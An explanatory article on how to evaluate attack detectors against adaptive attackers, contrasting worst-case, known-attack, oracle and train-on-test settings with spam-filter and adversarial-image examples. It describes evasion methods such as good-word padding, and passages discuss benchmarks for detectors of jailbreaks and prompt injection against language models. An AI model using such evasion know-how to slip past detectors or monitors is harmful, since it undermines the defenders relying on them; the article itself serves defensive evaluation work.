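# Evaluating detectors against attackers who adapt: the worst-case, known-attack, oracle and train-on-test settings

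## What a detector's score means when the attacker can respond

A detector is a classifier that sorts inputs into harmless and hostile. Examples include spam filters, malware scanners, network intrusion alarms and programs that look for forged images. Most detectors give each input a suspicion score and flag the input if its score passes a threshold that the operator has chosen. To measure a detector's performance, an evaluator runs it on inputs that people have already labelled as harmless or hostile and counts the mistakes. How well that count predicts later performance depends on whether attackers can learn about the detector and change what they send.

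### Twenty emails and a threshold

Statistical spam filters show the two steps plainly. Many of them use naive Bayes, a method that gives each word a weight and adds the weights up. Lowd and Meek, in *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*, write the score of a message as

log [P(spam) / P(legitimate)] + Σ log [P(word | spam) / P(word | legitimate)],

where the sum runs over the message's words (and any other features the filter uses) and the probabilities come from counts in mail that people have already sorted. A word that turns up more often in spam raises the score, a word more typical of legitimate mail lowers it, and the filter blocks the message when the total exceeds the threshold.

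Suppose a filter scores ten harmless and ten hostile emails, on a scale stretched to run from 0 to 100:

| Emails | Scores |
|---|---|
| Harmless | 3, 8, 12, 15, 21, 26, 34, 41, 58, 72 |
| Hostile | 29, 46, 55, 63, 69, 77, 81, 88, 93, 97 |

With the threshold at 60, the filter flags seven of the ten hostile emails. Its detection rate, the share of hostile inputs that it flags (also called the true-positive rate, TPR), is 70%. It also flags one harmless email, the one at 72, so its false-positive rate (FPR), the share of harmless inputs that it flags, is 10%. Neither figure means much without the other, because the operator can trade one for the other by moving the threshold:

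| Threshold | Detection rate | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 80% | 20% |
| 60 | 70% | 10% |
| 75 | 50% | 0% |

A third measure, the AUC, does not depend on a choice of threshold. It is the area under the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, which plots the detection rate against the false-positive rate for every possible threshold. *The Meaning and Use of the Area under a Receiver Operating Characteristic* (Hanley and McNeil, 1982), written for radiologists, explains this area as the chance that a randomly chosen diseased patient looks more suspicious than a randomly chosen healthy one. For a detector, it is the chance that a randomly chosen hostile input looks more suspicious than a randomly chosen harmless one. It can be calculated by comparing every hostile input with every harmless one, scoring 1 if the hostile input is the more suspicious, one half for a tie and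 0 otherwise, and averaging the scores.

The twenty emails make 100 such pairs. The five hostile emails that score 77 or more each outscore all ten harmless ones, which gives 50 pairs. Those at 63 and 69 outscore nine each, those at 46 and 55 outscore eight each, and the one at 29 outscores six. The hostile email scores higher in 50 + 18 + 16 + 6 = 90 of the 100 pairs, so the AUC is 90%, compared with 50% for guessing.

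Now suppose the senders can take 20 points off any hostile email's score by adding innocent-looking text. With the detector unchanged and the threshold still at 60, only the four highest-scoring hostile emails remain above it, and the detection rate drops from 70% to 40%. The AUC falls to 76.5%, where the half point comes from a tie at 26 between a hostile email and a harmless one. The false-positive rate stays at 10% because nobody has altered the harmless mail.

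An evasion is a hostile input that the detector fails to flag and that still does what the attacker wants. If a spammer garbles an advertisement so much that it gets past the detector but nobody can tell what it is selling, it does not count as an evasion.

### Why an ordinary held-out test fails

Machine learning evaluators usually keep some labelled examples out of training and score the detector only on those. This held-out test set guards against a detector that does well on its training examples but badly on fresh ones. It relies on what Biggio, Fumera and Roli (2014) call stationarity in *Security Evaluation of Pattern Classifiers under Attack*, the assumption that inputs in operation follow the same distribution as the data the designer collected. Cross-validation, which repeats the split many times and averages the results, relies on the same assumption, so more splits do not help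 when it fails.

An adaptive attacker changes the attack in response to the detector in use. The hostile inputs that reach the detector are then no longer a representative sample of past hostile inputs, because the attacker has chosen inputs that the detector misses.

In *Adversarial Classification*, Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004) measured how much a spam filter's detection rate can fall when the spammer adapts. They used cross-validation to test a naive Bayes filter on 2,412 legitimate messages from a linguistics mailing list and 481 spam messages sent to the same list. On unmodified mail, the filter missed 94 of the 481 spam messages, a detection rate of about 80%, and wrongly flagged 2 legitimate messages. They then simulated a spammer who knew the filter completely and could add up to 20 words to each message but not remove any. The filter missed all 481. It still wrongly flagged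 only 2 legitimate messages, so an operator who relied on complaints about lost mail would not have noticed the failure.

The same experiment also shows that a detector's score depends on the kind of attack. An attack family is a set of attacks made by one method and differing only in parameters such as strength. For example, adding ten words and adding twenty belong to one family, while replacing words with synonyms belongs to another. When Dalvi and colleagues allowed their spammer only synonyms, up to 20 of them, the filter missed 408 messages instead of 481. The detection rate was still only 15%, but testing against added words could not have produced this figure.

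Dalvi and colleagues point out that retraining with methods that track drifting data is insufficient in principle. These methods account for data that changes over time, but not for changes that depend on the classifier. The vocabulary of honest email shifts from year to year whatever filter people use, while spammers change theirs in response to the filter, towards wording it misses.

Retraining does help somewhat. Preliminary results in Lowd and Meek's study of good words favoured frequent retraining, particularly with extra weight on recent examples. Real attackers are also often much less skilled than simulated ones. Graham, who builds such filters, reported in *So Far, So Good* that spam designed to beat Bayesian filters had begun to arrive, but that his own filter still caught over 99.7% of spam. The tricks he saw, random dictionary words and chunks of neutral prose, did not work very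 well. This is consistent with the 481 misses, because Graham's filter faced the spam then in circulation, while the other filter faced an attacker who had its weights. A reader who sees only a detection rate cannot tell which of these situations it describes.

### What the attacker can see

How much an attacker gains depends heavily on their access to the detector. An attacker with full knowledge, or white-box access, knows the detector's training data, features, learning method and trained parameters. Biggio and Roli (2017) recommend this assumption for worst-case evaluation in *Wild Patterns*, a history of the field. An attacker with query access, or black-box access, can submit inputs and see the detector's scores or decisions, but not its internals. Many real attackers have an intermediate level of access, which the literature calls gray-box. They may, for example, know the type of model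 but not its parameters.

The term "black-box" does not specify whether an attacker can query the detector, or how many times. The taxonomy of attacks from the US standards institute, NIST (2025), has separate headings for white-box and black-box evasion, under a general division between what attackers know and what they can do. Apostol Vassilev, who co-wrote the taxonomy, lists query access in his slides as something attackers can do. So an attacker may know nothing of a detector's internals and also have no way to query it. Black-box attackers still know something about their target. As Biggio and Roli observe, anyone attacking a malware detector knows that it detects malware, and must have some idea which changes to a file could affect the verdict.

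Lowd and Meek measured how much queries help an attacker. They trained two kinds of filter on mail that Hotmail users had labelled, and set the false-positive rate at 10%. An attacker without any feedback, working from public word lists, could get half of the currently blocked spam past either filter by adding 150 words or fewer. An attacker who could send test messages and see the verdicts needed 30 words. Adding random dictionary words made a message look *more* like spam, which fits Graham's experience. When Lowd and Meek briefly tried a stricter false-positive rate of 5%, both filters became easier to fool. The twenty emails above show why. Letting more harmless mail through requires a higher threshold, which leaves the attacker fewer points to remove.

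The comparison of the two filters is a reason not to choose a detector by its ordinary test score. The second filter, a maximum entropy model (which also adds up word weights but fits them differently), missed 31% fewer spam messages than naive Bayes on unaltered mail. But it also had more words with very large negative weights, and an attacker who can find such a word can easily use it to disguise spam.

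Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, called it unrealistic to assume that an attacker has full knowledge of a classifier, because attackers usually have to learn about it through prior knowledge, observation and experiment. That is surely true of spammers. The argument for assuming full knowledge anyway, which Biggio and colleagues borrow from computer security, is that a designer should not let a system's safety depend on details staying secret, since secrets get out. What spammers actually know matters for predicting next month's spam, but anyone deciding whether to trust a filter against a determined opponent should not count on that opponent's ignorance.

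### Three fields that met the problem

Spam filters faced attackers who adapted over several years. Spammers first misspelled suspicious words and padded their messages with innocent ones. Biggio and Roli recount that in 2005 spammers began putting the whole message inside an attached image, which left text-based filters nothing to score. Filter builders responded with signatures of known spam images and software that extracts text from images. Spammers then added visual noise to defeat the extraction, and builders turned to classifiers trained on the images' visual features. A filter's score on a test set of text spam from 2004 could not have shown how well it would handle image spam.

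In intrusion detection, where software watches a network or its logs for break-ins, researchers had adopted machine learning's evaluation methods wholesale. Cárdenas and Baras (2006), in *Evaluation of Classifiers*, objected that those methods were developed for data that involved no opponent. They repeated a joke from the website taint.org that the Reuters-21578 data set, a standard collection of news articles, "never tried to evade your classifier".

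Researchers in image recognition came to this problem later than those working on spam. In 2014 researchers reported that changes to a picture too small for a person to notice could make deep neural networks fail to recognise objects. Others then rushed to propose defences. Biggio and Roli complain, with some justice, that much of this work rediscovered what spam researchers had known for a decade.

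### Who moves last

Cárdenas and Baras also give a small example that shows what an evaluator can gain by being explicit about the order of play. An intrusion detector raises an alarm on 75% of attacks and, rather badly, on 50% of harmless events. The operator must decide when to investigate. The attacker cannot disguise an attack but can choose *p*, the fraction of events that are attacks, and chooses it after learning the operator's policy. If the operator investigates exactly when there is an alarm, the chance of error is 0.25*p* + 0.5(1 − *p*), which an attacker can push up to 50% by hardly ever attacking. If the operator never investigates, the chance of error is simply *p*. But suppose the operator follows the alarms four-fifths of the time, at random, and ignores them otherwise. The error becomes

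0.8 × (0.5 − 0.25*p*) + 0.2*p* = 0.4,

and *p* has dropped out. The operator will be wrong 40% of the time whatever the attacker does. It is a poor result, but it is one that an attacker who moves second cannot make worse, so long as the alarm rates themselves stay fixed.

Dalvi and colleagues also tested how well the filter could respond to the spammer. After the spammer had added words, they rebuilt the filter around that spammer's exact strategy, and misses fell from 481 back to 93, with no legitimate mail flagged. Against a spammer who used synonyms, misses fell only to 164. These are good results for a filter whose builder knows what the spammer did, but they don't measure how the filter performs once the spammer sees it and tries again. When the researchers ran further rounds of the word-adding game, the two sides never settled. The words that spammers had added came to look suspicious,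 so the spammers dropped them. The same words then looked innocent again, and the spammers went back to using them. The filter's performance swung between two levels for as long as the game went on.

So the same spam and the same family of attack can produce a detection rate of 0% or 81%, depending on the order in which the attacker and defender move. To interpret any reported rate, a reader needs to know who moved last and what each side had seen before moving.

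Evaluators usually use one of four settings. In the worst-case setting, the evaluator fixes the detector, an attacker with full knowledge optimises against it, and the evaluator reports the lowest detection rate found. In the known-attack setting, the builder trains the detector on separate examples of the same attack families that the test will use. In the oracle setting, the evaluator also tells the detector which attack it faces and at what strength, so that it can use the model and threshold built for that case. In the train-on-test setting, the builder trains the detector, selects it or sets its threshold using output from the same attack run that supplies its score. Builders sometimes do this on purpose, to find an upper limit on the score, and sometimes by accident.

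## The four settings and what each number can bound

Which of the four settings a test belongs to depends on what the attacker knows about the detector, what access the detector's builder had to the attack, and which side moves last. The side that moves last makes the final choice after seeing some of what the other side chose.

| Setting | What the attacker knows of the detector | What the builder had of the attack | Who moves last |
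|---|---|---|---|
| Worst-case | Everything, including trained parameters and threshold | Nothing from the attack that sets the score | The attacker |
| Known-attack | Nothing | Separate examples of the same attack families | The builder |
| Oracle | Nothing | Separate examples of each family and, at test time, the name and strength of the attack in use | The builder, who picks a detector for each attack |
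| Train-on-test | Anything, up to full knowledge of an earlier version of the detector | Output of the scored attack run itself | The builder, after seeing that output |

In the worst-case setting, the builder may train on any attack that already exists when the evaluator fixes the detector. After that, nobody may change the detector or its threshold, whatever the test results. In the known-attack setting, "separate examples" means that the training data contains no scored input or near-copy of one. For example, a filter trained on one batch of word-padded spam and tested on another is in this setting.

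A held-out attack is an attack family that the builder keeps out of all training and tuning and uses only for scoring. The attacker designs it without seeing the detector, so neither side adapts to the other.

### Other names for the same tests

The names of the four settings are not standard, and many of the terms in use describe only the attacker or only the detector's builder. *Beyond AUROC* (2026), a study of detectors for jailbreaks (prompts that try to get a language model past its restrictions), assumes a "non-adaptive attacker" who submits published prompts without access to the detector. *PIDS-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for detectors of prompt injection (instructions that an attacker plants in text a language model will read), adopts a "static threat setting", in which the attacker draws on six fixed strategies and gets no feedback. Both terms rule out the worst-case setting, but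 neither specifies what the builder had seen. *PIDS-Bench* compares detectors trained on its own examples with outside products used as supplied. The first group is in the known-attack setting, but the word "static" does not specify which setting the outside products are in.

Other terms describe only the data. *On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security* (2026) tests detectors of attacks on AI agents in two ways. Its "in-distribution" test, which corresponds to the known-attack setting, includes every type of attack in both the training and the test data. Its "out-of-distribution" test, which corresponds to the held-out attack, holds out one of seven attack families at a time.

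*NeuroTrace* (2026), which presents a detector for images altered to fool a classifier, splits known-attack testing into two tests. The "intra-attack" test trains a separate detector for each attack family and scores it on that family alone. The "multi-attack" test trains one detector on a mixture of the families and scores it on each in turn. *NeuroTrace* rightly avoids calling the multi-attack result "attack-agnostic", since the detector has seen every attack in training. The intra-attack scores need even more care. They are an oracle result, because someone has to route each attack to the matching detector, although a table of them looks like the record of a single detector.

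"Worst-case" also has narrower uses. *Yes, Machine Learning Can Be More Secure!* (2017), on Android malware, uses "the worst-case setting" for an attack with perfect knowledge, so the term describes only what the attacker knows. Granese, Picot and colleagues (2022), in *MEAD*, use "worst-case" for the worst result over a fixed list of attacks. They run these attacks on each image and credit the detector only if it catches every one that fooled the classifier. This rule is demanding, but they acknowledge that their attackers know nothing about the detector, so it is not a worst-case test by the definition in the table. The closest term to that definition is the "white-box attacker" of *Learning to Verify* (2026), who knows the detector's decision rule and tries to fool the classifier and evade the detector at the same time.

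### Three things called an oracle

In the oracle setting, an oracle tells the detector which attack it faces. Researchers in steganalysis, the detection of messages hidden in images and other media, have long run tests of this kind. *Deep learning is a good steganalysis tool when embedding key is reused* (2015) describes a "clairvoyant scenario" in which the analyst knows the hiding algorithm, the relative size of the message and the statistics of the image source, but not the secret key. The paper treats this scenario as a laboratory exercise for judging a hiding method's security. *Steganalyzer performances in operational contexts* (2016) contrasts it with the more realistic case in which the analyst does not know which algorithm the sender used.

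Papers about attacks often use "oracle" to mean the detector itself, which gives the attacker a verdict on every query. This query access helps the attacker, whereas the oracle in the oracle setting helps the defender, so "the oracle result" can mean opposite things in different papers.

Software testers use "oracle" in a third sense, for a program that checks whether an output is correct. In attack research, it checks whether an altered attack still works. *Cross-Site Scripting Adversarial Attacks Based on Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Pasini, Maragliano and colleagues, 2025) describes an oracle for cross-site scripting, in which an attacker plants a script in a web page so that visitors' browsers run it. The oracle puts each altered input into a template page and checks for the change in page structure that a working attack would cause.

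Pasini and colleagues used the oracle to re-examine an earlier attack with a reported evasion rate of over 90%. In their replication, the attack got past three detectors 98% to nearly 100% of the time, but 6–7% of the inputs that got through no longer worked as attacks. The detectors' preprocessing also replaced unfamiliar fragments with a blank marker, and after that step 93–98% of the evading inputs no longer contained a recognisable attack. The attacker had mostly learned to trigger the blank marker. They then penalised the attacker in training for any input that the oracle rejected after preprocessing. Evasion stayed at 97–98%, and the share of ruined inputs fell to about 0.1% or less. The detectors were therefore weak, but the original experiment could not have shown this because it could not distinguish an evasion from a broken attack.

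### Zero, limited and perfect knowledge

Many papers sort tests by the attacker's knowledge alone. The usual reference is Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, who examined ten methods for detecting adversarial examples, images altered slightly so that a classifier mislabels them. They define three attackers:

- A zero-knowledge attacker attacks the classifier without knowing that a detector is in place.
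- A limited-knowledge attacker knows the detection method and how the builder trained it, but has neither the trained detector nor the exact training data.
- A perfect-knowledge attacker also has the detector's parameters, and tries to fool the classifier and the detector at once.

Carlini and Wagner credit this scheme to *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2017), although that paper defines only the perfect- and limited-knowledge attackers. In both papers, the limited-knowledge attacker gathers data similar to the builder's, trains a substitute detector on it, attacks the substitute with full knowledge of it, and sends the results to the real target. Biggio and colleagues add that an attacker with query access should label the gathered data with the real detector's classifications, so that the substitute copies its mistakes too.

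The perfect-knowledge attacker belongs to the worst-case setting. The zero-knowledge attacker appears in several settings, because the three knowledge levels don't specify what the detector's builder had. If the builder trained on the same attack family, a zero-knowledge test is a known-attack test. If the detector is also given the attack's name, it is an oracle test. If the builder never saw the family, it is a held-out test. The limited-knowledge attacker fits none of the four settings. A detection rate against this attacker is worth reporting, but it should be labeled limited-knowledge rather than worst-case.

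An attacker can always ignore information, so the best attack with perfect knowledge is at least as good as the best with limited knowledge, which is at least as good as the best with zero knowledge. Carlini and Wagner use this ordering to avoid unnecessary tests, since a detector that fails against a zero-knowledge attacker will also fail against the others. They consider the limited-knowledge test interesting only when a detector withstands the zero-knowledge attack but fails against the perfect-knowledge one.

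### Four detectors and four attacks

The detection rates in this table are invented. All four detectors have the same false-positive rate.

| | A1 | A2 | A3 | A4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D1 | 95% | 40% | 60% | 50% |
| D2 | 50% | 90% | 55% | 45% |
| D3 | 85% | 80% | 10% | 30% |
| D4 | 80% | 75% | 96% | 12% |

A1 and A2 are known attacks, and the builder has separate examples of both. D1 specializes in A1, D2 specializes in A2, and D3 handles both fairly well. An attacker with full knowledge of D3 then produces A3, and D3 catches only 10% of it. The builder retrains on A3's output to make D4, which catches 96% of that same output. An attacker with full knowledge of D4 then produces A4, and D4 catches 12% of it. Each column is a fixed collection of inputs, so the evaluator can also run A3 through detectors that the attacker who made it never saw.

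The four settings give very different accounts of this one contest:

| Setting | Detection rate | Source of the figure |
|---|---|---|
| Train-on-test | 96% | D4 on the A3 output it learned from |
| Oracle | 92.5% | Mean of D1 on A1 and D2 on A2 |
| Known-attack | 82.5% | D3's mean on A1 and A2 |
| Worst-case | 10% | D3 on A3 |

All of these figures are calculated correctly, and a builder could report any of them as "the detection rate of our system". The 96% figure is the most misleading because the detector's rate falls to 12% the next time someone attacks it.

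The settings also disagree about which detector to buy:

| Detector | Mean on the known attacks | Lowest of the four columns |
|---|---|---|
| D3 | 82.5% | 10% |
| D4 | 77.5% | 12% |
| D2 | 70% | 45% |
| D1 | 67.5% | 40% |

D3 ranks first on known attacks and last in the worst case, and the first column of figures gives no sign of this. Lowd and Meek found a milder example when they compared two spam filters.

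### Why a generous setting cannot score lower

Part of the pattern in these figures follows from the definitions. Write *u*(*D*, *A*) for the detection rate of detector *D* on attack *A* at a fixed false-positive rate, and *S* for the set of known attacks. Then for any detector *D*:

min over all *A* of *u*(*D*, *A*)
≤ min over *A* in *S* of *u*(*D*, *A*)
≤ mean over *A* in *S* of *u*(*D*, *A*)
≤ mean over *A* in *S* of [max over *D*′ of *u*(*D*′, *A*)]

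From top to bottom, the four lines for D3 are the worst-case rate (10%), the lowest known-attack rate (80%), the average known-attack rate (82.5%) and the oracle rate (92.5%). In the oracle line, *D*′ ranges over the detectors that the oracle may choose from.

The known attacks are among those the threat model permits, and adding attacks to a list cannot raise its minimum. A list's minimum cannot exceed its average, even if the evaluator weights the attacks by how common they are. The last step holds because *D* is one of the oracle's candidates, so the best candidate does at least as well as *D* on every attack, and averaging preserves that order.

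The chain depends on two conditions that published comparisons can easily break. The first is that all the rates must be measured at the same false-positive rate. In the twenty-email example, lowering the threshold raised the detection rate without improving the filter. A worst-case run with a low threshold can therefore appear to beat a known-attack run with a higher one. An oracle that chooses a new threshold for each attack must also keep the false-positive rate the same.

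The other condition is that *D* is among the oracle's candidates. If the only candidate in the invented table were D4, the "oracle" would score 77.5%, five points below D3's known-attack result. This could happen in practice if the builder trains a separate specialist for each attack and each specialist gets too few examples. Adding the general detector to the candidates fixes the problem.

Because of the chain, a poor result in a generous setting is more informative than a good one. No detector in the table catches more than 50% of A4, even when the attack is known in advance. An evaluator who needs 60% against every permitted attack can therefore reject all four detectors without further testing. But the oracle's 92.5% on the known attacks gives no lower bound on the worst case. It is consistent with a worst case of 90% and with the 10% that D3 actually got.

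The train-on-test figure has no fixed place in the chain because it concerns an attack outside *S*. It exceeds the oracle figure here, but might not against a harder attack.

### The value of moving last

Suppose these four detectors and four attacks are the only ones that exist. If the builder must choose a detector first, the attacker will respond with the attack that detector handles worst. The worst-case results are 40% for D1, 45% for D2, 10% for D3 and 12% for D4, so the builder chooses D2, and the max-min value is 45%.

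If the order is reversed, the attacker commits first and the builder responds with the detector that works best against that attack. The best detection rates are 95% for A1, 90% for A2, 96% for A3 and 50% for A4, so the attacker chooses A4 and the builder responds with D1. The resulting 50% is the min-max value, which is the detection rate an oracle defender gets against an attacker who knows that the oracle exists.

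Moving last can never hurt. Take any detector *D*₀ and any attack *A*₀. Then

min over *A* of *u*(*D*₀, *A*) ≤ *u*(*D*₀, *A*₀) ≤ max over *D* of *u*(*D*, *A*₀).

The left side does not depend on *A*₀ and the right side does not depend on *D*₀, so the inequality still holds when the builder picks the *D*₀ that makes the left side largest and the attacker picks the *A*₀ that makes the right side smallest. This gives max-min ≤ min-max. The difference, five points here, is the value of seeing the other side's choice before making one's own.

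A builder can recover most of those five points by randomising, sending each input to D1 with probability 9/11 and to D2 with probability 2/11. The detection rate on A4 is then (9 × 50% + 2 × 45%)/11, or about 49.1%. On A2 it is (9 × 40% + 2 × 90%)/11, also about 49.1%, and A1 and A3 are detected more often. The false-positive rate does not change, because the two detectors share it. An attacker who mixes A2 and A4 in a ratio of one to ten can hold every detector to 49.1% or less, so neither side can do better and it no longer matters who moves first. Cárdenas and Baras's operator randomised in the same way, by ignoring some alarms at random. Randomising works only while the attacker cannot predict the draw. An attacker who can resend one message until it reaches the weaker detector gets past the mixture much more than 50.9% of the time.

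Roussillon and Loiseau (2021), in *Scalable Optimal Classifiers for Adversarial Settings Under Uncertainty*, analyse a much larger version of this game. Their defender may use any classifier, is penalised for each false alarm and is unsure what the attacker wants. They find that equilibria exist only in mixed strategies, in which both sides randomise, and that the defender's equilibrium strategy is always a max-min one, including when the attacker observes the defence before acting. To randomise, the defender can assign each possible input a probability of detection, draw one threshold at random between 0 and 1, and flag every input whose assigned probability reaches it.

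Randomising over attacks also helps a defender who owns one specialist per attack but has no oracle to say which attack is under way. Granese, Romanelli and Piantanida (2024), in *Optimal Zero-Shot Detector for Multi-Armed Attacks*, measure such a defender by regret, the loss compared with using the specialist for the attack actually in use. Let *q*ₖ be the verdict of specialist *k* on an input, expressed as a probability that the input is hostile. They look for the combined verdict *q* that solves

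min over *q* of [max over *k* of KL(*q*ₖ ‖ *q*)],

where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one probability distribution departs from another. Once the attacker may mix attacks, min and max can change places, and the solution is a weighted average of the specialists' verdicts, with new weights for every input. The guarantee assumes that an effective specialist exists for each attack. Against a new attack they can offer only a weaker bound, which loosens as the new attack moves further from the old ones. (Their paper also has an "oracle", a function that gives the true label of any input, which is a close relative of the checker that Pasini and colleagues built.)

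### Choosing a detector on the test sample

A builder who moves last can also gain from luck. Any measured detection rate comes from a finite sample, so it falls above or below the true rate. A builder who compares several detectors on the test sample and reports the highest score is selecting for favorable sampling error as well as for a better detector.

Suppose ten detectors all have a true detection rate of 70%, and the evaluator scores each on 100 hostile inputs. Chance alone gives each measured rate a standard deviation of about 4.6 points. If the detectors' errors are independent, the best of the ten will score about 77% on average, although it is no better than the others. With 10,000 inputs, this overestimate shrinks to less than one point. It is smaller when the detectors make similar mistakes and larger when the evaluator searches through thousands of settings.

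The general statement needs only one line. If *û*(*D*) is the measured rate and is right on average for each detector, then

E[max over *D* of *û*(*D*)] ≥ max over *D* of E[*û*(*D*)] = max over *D* of *u*(*D*),

where E stands for the average over possible test samples. The inequality holds because on every sample the highest measured rate is at least as high as the measured rate of any detector named in advance. The same inflation occurs when the builder uses the test sample to pick a threshold, a set of features or the moment to stop training. Scoring the winner on fresh inputs removes it.

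D4's 96% is inflated for two reasons. D4 was trained on the same outputs it is scored on, and those outputs came from an attack aimed at D3. Generating new A3 inputs against D3 would fix only the first problem, turning the test into an ordinary known-attack test. The score might drop a little, or hardly at all. The attack would still target a detector that is no longer in use, and an evaluator would find the 12% only by running a new attack on D4.

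Repeating the retraining many times may not help either. *Are Odds Really Odd?* (2019) describes a detector that went through 25 rounds of retraining. In each round, the researchers attacked the current version and trained it further on 1,000 of the resulting images and 1,000 harmless ones. The finished detector caught a high share of images from an earlier attack that did not target it, but it failed completely when the researchers ran the adaptive attack again on the final version. This shows that a detector trained on many rounds of adaptive attacks still has to be attacked in its final form. The result covers only one kind of detector, which works from an image classifier's raw class scores, so retraining may still help other kinds.

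### What an attack run can prove

The worst-case detection rate is the lowest rate under any attack the threat model permits, and nobody can run every such attack. For image classifiers, *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent* (2025) notes that checking whether any permitted change to an image alters its label is computationally intractable in general. Evaluators therefore run a particular attack, and the accuracy they measure under it is an upper bound on the worst-case accuracy. Likewise, if an attack on a detector finds working evasions for 90% of the hostile inputs, the worst-case detection rate on that sample is at most 10%, and anyone can confirm this by checking the evasions. If the attack finds none, a better one might still find some, as *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (2022) points out.

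The ranking of the four invented detectors is not a fair worst-case comparison, because D3 and D4 each faced an attack designed for them and D1 and D2 did not. D2's 45% is its lowest rate across four attacks, all of which were either general or designed for another detector. An attacker who studied D2 as closely as A3's maker studied D3 might push its rate below 10% as well. The table shows that D3 is a bad choice against an informed attacker, but it gives no good reason to trust D2. A fair comparison would need a separate attack on each detector, developed with similar effort.

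Evaluators can tighten the upper bound without inventing a new attack by choosing the most effective known attack for each input separately. *New CleverHans Feature* (2018), which announces an addition to a software library for attacking classifiers, calls this attack bundling. Suppose that each of 100 attacks gets past a detector on a different 1% of the inputs. A table of attacks would show a detection rate of 99% for every attack. An attacker who knows the detector can pick the attack that works on each input and never be caught, so the true rate is 0%. The inequality chain already covers bundling, because choosing among known attacks for each input is itself a permitted attack.

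Bundled scores need care over which images they count. In the *MEAD* experiments, Granese and colleagues tested a detector called feature squeezing on small colour photographs. For one way of limiting the alterations, its AUC was about 93% against attacks built on three of their four objectives (the quantity an attack tries to maximise) and 73.5% against the fourth. When the detector had to catch every successful attack on an image, its AUC was 75.4%, higher than against the fourth objective alone, although a stricter rule should not raise the score. They explain that such reversals can arise because the tests drop altered images that fail to fool the classifier. If the fourth objective's attack fails on an image but another attack succeeds, the image is left out of the fourth objective's score but stays in the combined score, so the two scores cover different sets of images. An evaluation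 that compares settings has to start every attack from the same inputs and state how it treats failed attempts.

A strong worst-case run may also bound robustness against weaker attackers. *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* (2025) argues that robustness measured under a white-box attack is an upper bound on true worst-case robustness and a conservative lower bound on robustness against attackers with less information, who should not be stronger than a fully informed one. Carlini and Wagner similarly infer that a limited-knowledge attack will fail if the perfect-knowledge attack has failed.

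The upper bound follows from logic, but the lower bound depends on how well the informed attacker searched. Many white-box attacks follow the gradient, the direction in which a small change to the input moves the detector's score fastest. Some defences make the gradient less useful to attackers without removing the inputs that evade detection, a fault called gradient masking. An attack that transfers inputs from a substitute model does not need the target's gradient, so it can succeed where the better-informed attack failed. *New CleverHans Feature* treats good results against gradient-based attacks combined with poor results against transferred attacks as a sign of masking. An evaluator who has run both kinds of attack should also include the less-informed attacker's successes in the worst-case minimum, since a fully informed attacker could have sent the same inputs.

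## Choosing the setting and writing down the threat model

An evaluator should choose the setting based on the claim that the detection rate will have to support. The evaluator has to decide on that claim before the test, because someone who has already seen the rate will be tempted to pick whichever claim fits it.

| Claim the evaluator wants to make | Setting | Claim that people often wrongly base on the same number |
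|---|---|---|
| The detector resists attackers who know how it works | Worst-case | It will catch this share of next month's attacks |
| The detector catches the attacks now in circulation | Known-attack | It will go on catching attackers once they adapt |
| This signal could suffice if we knew the attack | Oracle | A single deployed detector will do this well |
| The attack leaves a trace that a detector can learn | Train-on-test | The detector will catch the next run of the attack |

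A worst-case rate is a poor forecast of how a detector will perform on ordinary traffic. An informed attacker defeated the statistical spam filter that Dalvi and colleagues tested, but Graham's results show that an operator who rejected all such filters for that reason would have gone without a useful product.

The known-attack rate is a better forecast if the test sample has the same mix of attack families as the traffic. The forecast no longer holds when attackers change their methods. A builder who wants to claim that the detector also catches unseen families needs to test it on a held-out attack.

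Oracle runs help a builder decide whether a signal is worth pursuing. Suppose a specialist detector for forged images is given the forging method and its strength, and still misses half the forgeries. A general detector chosen from the same candidates will do no better on average, by the inequality chain in the previous section. If the specialist does well, the signal exists, but someone still has to work out which method a forger used.

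A train-on-test score is most informative when it is low. If a detector trained on the outputs it is scored on still cannot separate them from harmless inputs, that kind of detector has found no usable signal in them. A high score is weaker evidence, because a flexible model can memorise a few hundred examples that have nothing in common.

The purpose of the work also affects the choice. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) gives three reasons to test defences against attacks: to stop a real attacker, to find out how badly a system can fail, and to compare machines with people. The second reason can justify a worst-case test even where nobody is attacking. If a system fails one time in a billion, a million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of revealing the failure, but an attacker who searches for it may find it.

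### The dispute over the fully informed attacker

Researchers disagree about how much weight the worst-case setting deserves. In their guide, Carlini and colleagues argue that testing a defence against attackers who do not adapt is "of very limited utility". Existing attacks have been tuned only against existing defences, so a new defence may stop them merely because nobody has adjusted them yet. Carlini and colleagues also see no justification for testing against an attacker who is unaware of the defence. Carlini and Wagner had used such an attacker, but only to show that some detectors failed even this easy test, and according to the guide they now regret not saying so explicitly.

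The case for assuming an attacker with full knowledge rests on Kerckhoffs's principle from cryptography, which holds that a system's safety should not depend on secret details. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), a paper on defences for language models, argues that assuming an attacker who knows the design and has ample computing power also makes the result reflect the strength of the defence rather than the limitations of one attacker.

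Miller, Xiang and Kesidis (2019), in *Adversarial Learning in Statistical Classification*, object to a standard under which a defence's authors must show that no informed attacker can evade detection. They consider the case of an image classifier with a separate detector beside it, and make four main points:

- The standard does not mention false positives, although any detector can catch everything by flagging everything.
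- The attacker knows the classifier, the detector and even the threshold, while the defender knows nothing about the attack. Meeting the standard may be impossible under those conditions.
- In a security-sensitive organisation, knowledge of the detector would have to come from an insider, and organisations have other safeguards against insiders.
- An attacker can learn about the classifier by querying it, but may have no way to query the detector.

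They would instead test against an attacker who knows everything about the classifier but nothing about the detector, and they call this setting fairer and more realistic.

Their own results show how much this choice matters. In experiments on small colour photographs, an attack counted as successful only if the altered image fooled the classifier and escaped the detector. Larger alterations were more likely to fool the classifier but easier to detect, so the success rate peaked at a moderate strength. It reached about 13% for an attacker who knew only the classifier and about 25% for one who also knew the detector.

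Both camps can use this result. Knowledge of the detector roughly doubled the attacker's success, so a test that withheld it would have made the detector look much better than it was. But the detector still caught about three-quarters of the informed attacker's images. If attempts are independent, that attacker needs four on average to succeed once. The failed attempts would matter little to a spammer but might expose an intruder. The 25% success rate also comes from a single attack, and a better one might succeed more often.

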